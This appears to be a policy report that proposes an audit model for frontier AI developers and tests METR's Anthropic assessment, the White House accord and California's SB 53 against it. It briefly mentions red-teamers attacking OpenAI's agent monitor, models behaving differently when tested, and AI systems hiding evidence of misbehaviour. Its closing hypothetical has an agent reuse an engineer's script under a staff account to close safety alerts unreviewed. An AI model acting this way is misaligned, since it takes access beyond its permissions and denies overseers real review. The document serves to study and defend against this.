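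Who sets the date of an audit matters for models as well as for workplaces, because a developer that picks the date can also pick which version of its model the auditors see. The CASE assessment recommends a quarterly cycle, which suits a company checking its own progress but gives everyone time to prepare. An auditor could instead ask the operator, without warning, to stop a running agent, and time how long it takes. Telukunta and colleagues report from their own experience that override and rollback mechanisms stayed useful only when staff practiced using them in drills.

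To have sufficient variety, an auditor needs records from which it can answer its question and the freedom to ask new ones. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent is allowed to read confidential information about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log can show that both agents stayed within their permissions without showing whether the confidential information reached the traders. To show that, the record must identify what kind of information each agent handled and whether one message derived from the other. Janssen argues this from the structure of the examples. He has planned an experiment with three expert panels but reports no results yet.

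A developer's internal auditors must be independent of the teams they examine, while the authority's auditors must be independent of the whole company. The company can still pay for the audit, for example through a levy, as long as the authority selects the auditor and sets the scope. Even an AI auditor that meets these conditions may share the blind spots of the system it audits if both are built on the same model.

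Telukunta and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they used AI to sort 363 candidate reports of agent failures. Two runs of one model with differently worded instructions agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Agreement with another company's model was only 0.64. Reviewing the disagreements between the two companies' models added twelve incidents to a collection of fifty, while the same-model check had added none. The extra incidents suggest that the second model was catching real omissions, though two models may also disagree because one is worse.

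Finally, the findings must go to someone with the power to act. Data & Society recommends giving oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. A simple check is to ask what happened after the last serious finding. In a company, managers might have withdrawn an agent's permission to make payments. A public authority might have made a developer postpone a release until the auditors had returned and seen the repair.

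## How current AI audits compare with the model

None of three prominent American arrangements for checking AI developers passes all five tests. In 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates the most capable ("frontier") AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the developer Anthropic from inside. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Only California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is law, and it relies mostly on documents that developers write about themselves.

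| Test | METR at Anthropic (completed) | White House accord (promised) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Internal data and interviews, but Anthropic could refuse requests | Depends on what each company agrees with its auditor | Mainly developers' own documents |
| Timing | Anthropic knew the dates | A deadline for hiring, none for finishing an audit | Requires no audit visits |
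| Variety | Wide, but Anthropic dropped one planned check | Whether safety controls work | Mostly what developers disclose |
| Independence | No fee, but Anthropic controlled access and redactions | The company hires the auditor | Developers choose any outside assessors |
| Power to act | METR can only publish | A committee of the company's board oversees the response | The state can fine developers that break the law |

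### METR's work at Anthropic

Outside evaluators usually see much less than METR did. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

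The fullest American example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI.

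Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected. METR saw scores for unreleased models, although it did not ask to try those models itself. It also learned when models had become available to most Anthropic employees. Someone who only watches public launches can't tell that a stronger model is already helping to build the next one.

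Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but the results of METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

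The companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), better illustrates what direct access adds. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at a factor of less than 2. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

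The public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher, finding that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of model use.

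METR had much less control over the scope of its work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. But if a company can cancel part of its own audit, the auditor lacks the freedom it needs to pass the variety test.

Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. METR published a table of what it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to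 trust METR about what the missing evidence implies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. On 10 November, five days after METR published both papers, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It is unclear how much METR's work contributed to this conclusion.

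### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) notes that federal legislation could follow. The September text gave no dates, but Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force.

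By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The audits themselves have no deadline.

An auditor who starts work in early January may therefore find that the company has not yet settled the standards for its controls. That would make it hard for an auditor who only checks compliance, but one acting as a System 3* could still begin by looking at what the safety team actually does.

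Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in formal standards. But the gap matters because a developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and still say it had kept its promise.

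In the process Desai describes, auditors identify risks, internal teams deal with them, and the board committee oversees the findings and the response. The auditor would then be a System 3* for the company, not the public, and would work best if the board insisted on seeing the raw findings.

Anthropic may not have to change much to fit the model. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That rule is sensible, but for now Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and applies the rule to them itself.

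### SB 53 and other state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks, but the Act does not require it to hire any. A developer that hires an assessor chooses it, pays it and sets the scope of its work.

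*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. California is still making basic choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The report concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks.

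In Beer's terms, the published framework is routine reporting and the incident report is an alarm. The Act's whistleblower protection comes closer to an audit, because an employee can describe something the company left out. But the state has to wait for an employee to come forward, whereas it could send an auditor at any time. California could add a System 3* to the "verify" half of the approach.

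### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence that evaluation findings lead to repairs. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. It classifies 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

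Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then searched for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted only responses that the company had documented publicly and linked explicitly to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

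The 86 per cent of serious findings that companies appear to have ignored may include faults they fixed quietly or without crediting the people who found them. The sample also includes academic work that no company had asked for, so companies might respond better to an agreed audit. Still, outsiders can't tell a silent repair from no repair, which is a good reason to make developers document what they did.

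A company's public response to an audit still needs checking. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

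### Payment, secrecy, expertise and ageing methods

An auditor who relies on the audited company for income may soften the findings to avoid losing the next contract. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. Some outside evaluators had funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

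METR has largely avoided this problem. It is funded by donations, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. But METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor funded by donations still needs the company to invite it in, so a legal right of entry would do more for its independence than changing who pays it.

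Trade secrets are a harder problem because Anthropic redacts them partly for safety. If METR had published the details of how one company speeds up its research, others might have used them to go faster too. This justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from a public authority that can keep them confidential. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full record, including confidential material, to the company and the body that oversees its verifiers. A business that uses the model would learn only how it performs in that business's own setting.

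*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a guarantee that developers cannot block them. It also considers an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw from an assessment. More companies might then agree to take part, but any of them could leave as soon as the findings looked bad.

Auditors can also leak or lose what they learn. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the company's own machines reduces this risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR staff using company equipment in Anthropic's offices. But a company might then be able to see which files the auditors open and guess what they suspect. A sealed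 copy of the records, held on machines that only the auditors control, would prevent that.

An assessment that takes two and a half people eleven weeks requires 27.5 person-weeks of work. Four such assessments a year at each of the six companies in the accord would require 660 person-weeks, or about 14 people working full time. The harder part is finding 14 people who are both expert and independent. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since changed jobs, one moving to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services.

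Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to test controls and evidence. A mixed team would need fewer of the scarcest specialists. A waiting period before auditors could join a company they had examined would help keep them independent, although it would make the job less attractive.

Audit methods also go out of date quickly. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and asked them questions, which is a poor way to test an agent that works by itself for hours. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmarks to show further progress. Auditors can replace old tests, but they can also rely less on tests and read more records of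 ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Those records also need protection. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat their monitoring tools as critical to security.

### An audit that would pass all five tests

Suppose a state gives a public authority the right to enter AI developers' offices, open their records and hold back a model. Every Monday the authority draws a random number from 1 to 13 for each developer, and auditors visit that week if the number is 1. The developers know the odds and what the auditors may open, but nobody knows the dates in advance.

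In March the draw picks a developer that said in its latest safety report that an engineer reviews every serious alert about its internal agents. Three AI specialists and an accountant arrive on Tuesday morning. The authority selected them and pays them from a levy on all developers. None of them owns shares in the company or has discussed a job with it in the past two years.

The auditors take a sealed copy of the last quarter's logs before explaining what they are interested in. They draw 300 of its 20,000 alerts at random. In 297 cases, an engineer opened the alert, read the agent's actions and gave a reason for closing it. The other three alerts were closed within two seconds, all under the same engineer's name. The company's report has no category for review time.

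The auditors set aside the rest of their plan and search the whole archive for alerts that closed this quickly. They find 212. Payroll records, which the safety team does not keep, show that the engineer was on leave on most of those days. A colleague explains that the engineer once wrote a script to clear a backlog of duplicate alerts. One of the company's agents had found the script and kept using it. Every alert had a reviewer's name attached, so the safety team had reported in good faith that engineers were reviewing them all.

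The company and the authority receive the full findings that week. Other developers get an anonymous warning to check for similar scripts. The public gets a summary. The authority decides what to leave out and marks each omission.

The company then has fourteen days to document what it has changed and why. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* also proposes this requirement. The company may not release its next model until the authority accepts the repair. The company deletes the script, bars agents from using staff accounts and has engineers read all 212 alerts, nine of which need action.

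The auditors return without notice to test the repair. They draw 300 new alerts and check whether engineers read them. They also look for faults the repair may have caused, such as urgent alerts waiting for days because the script no longer clears the duplicates. If they find any, the release stays on hold. The company remains in the Monday draw throughout.
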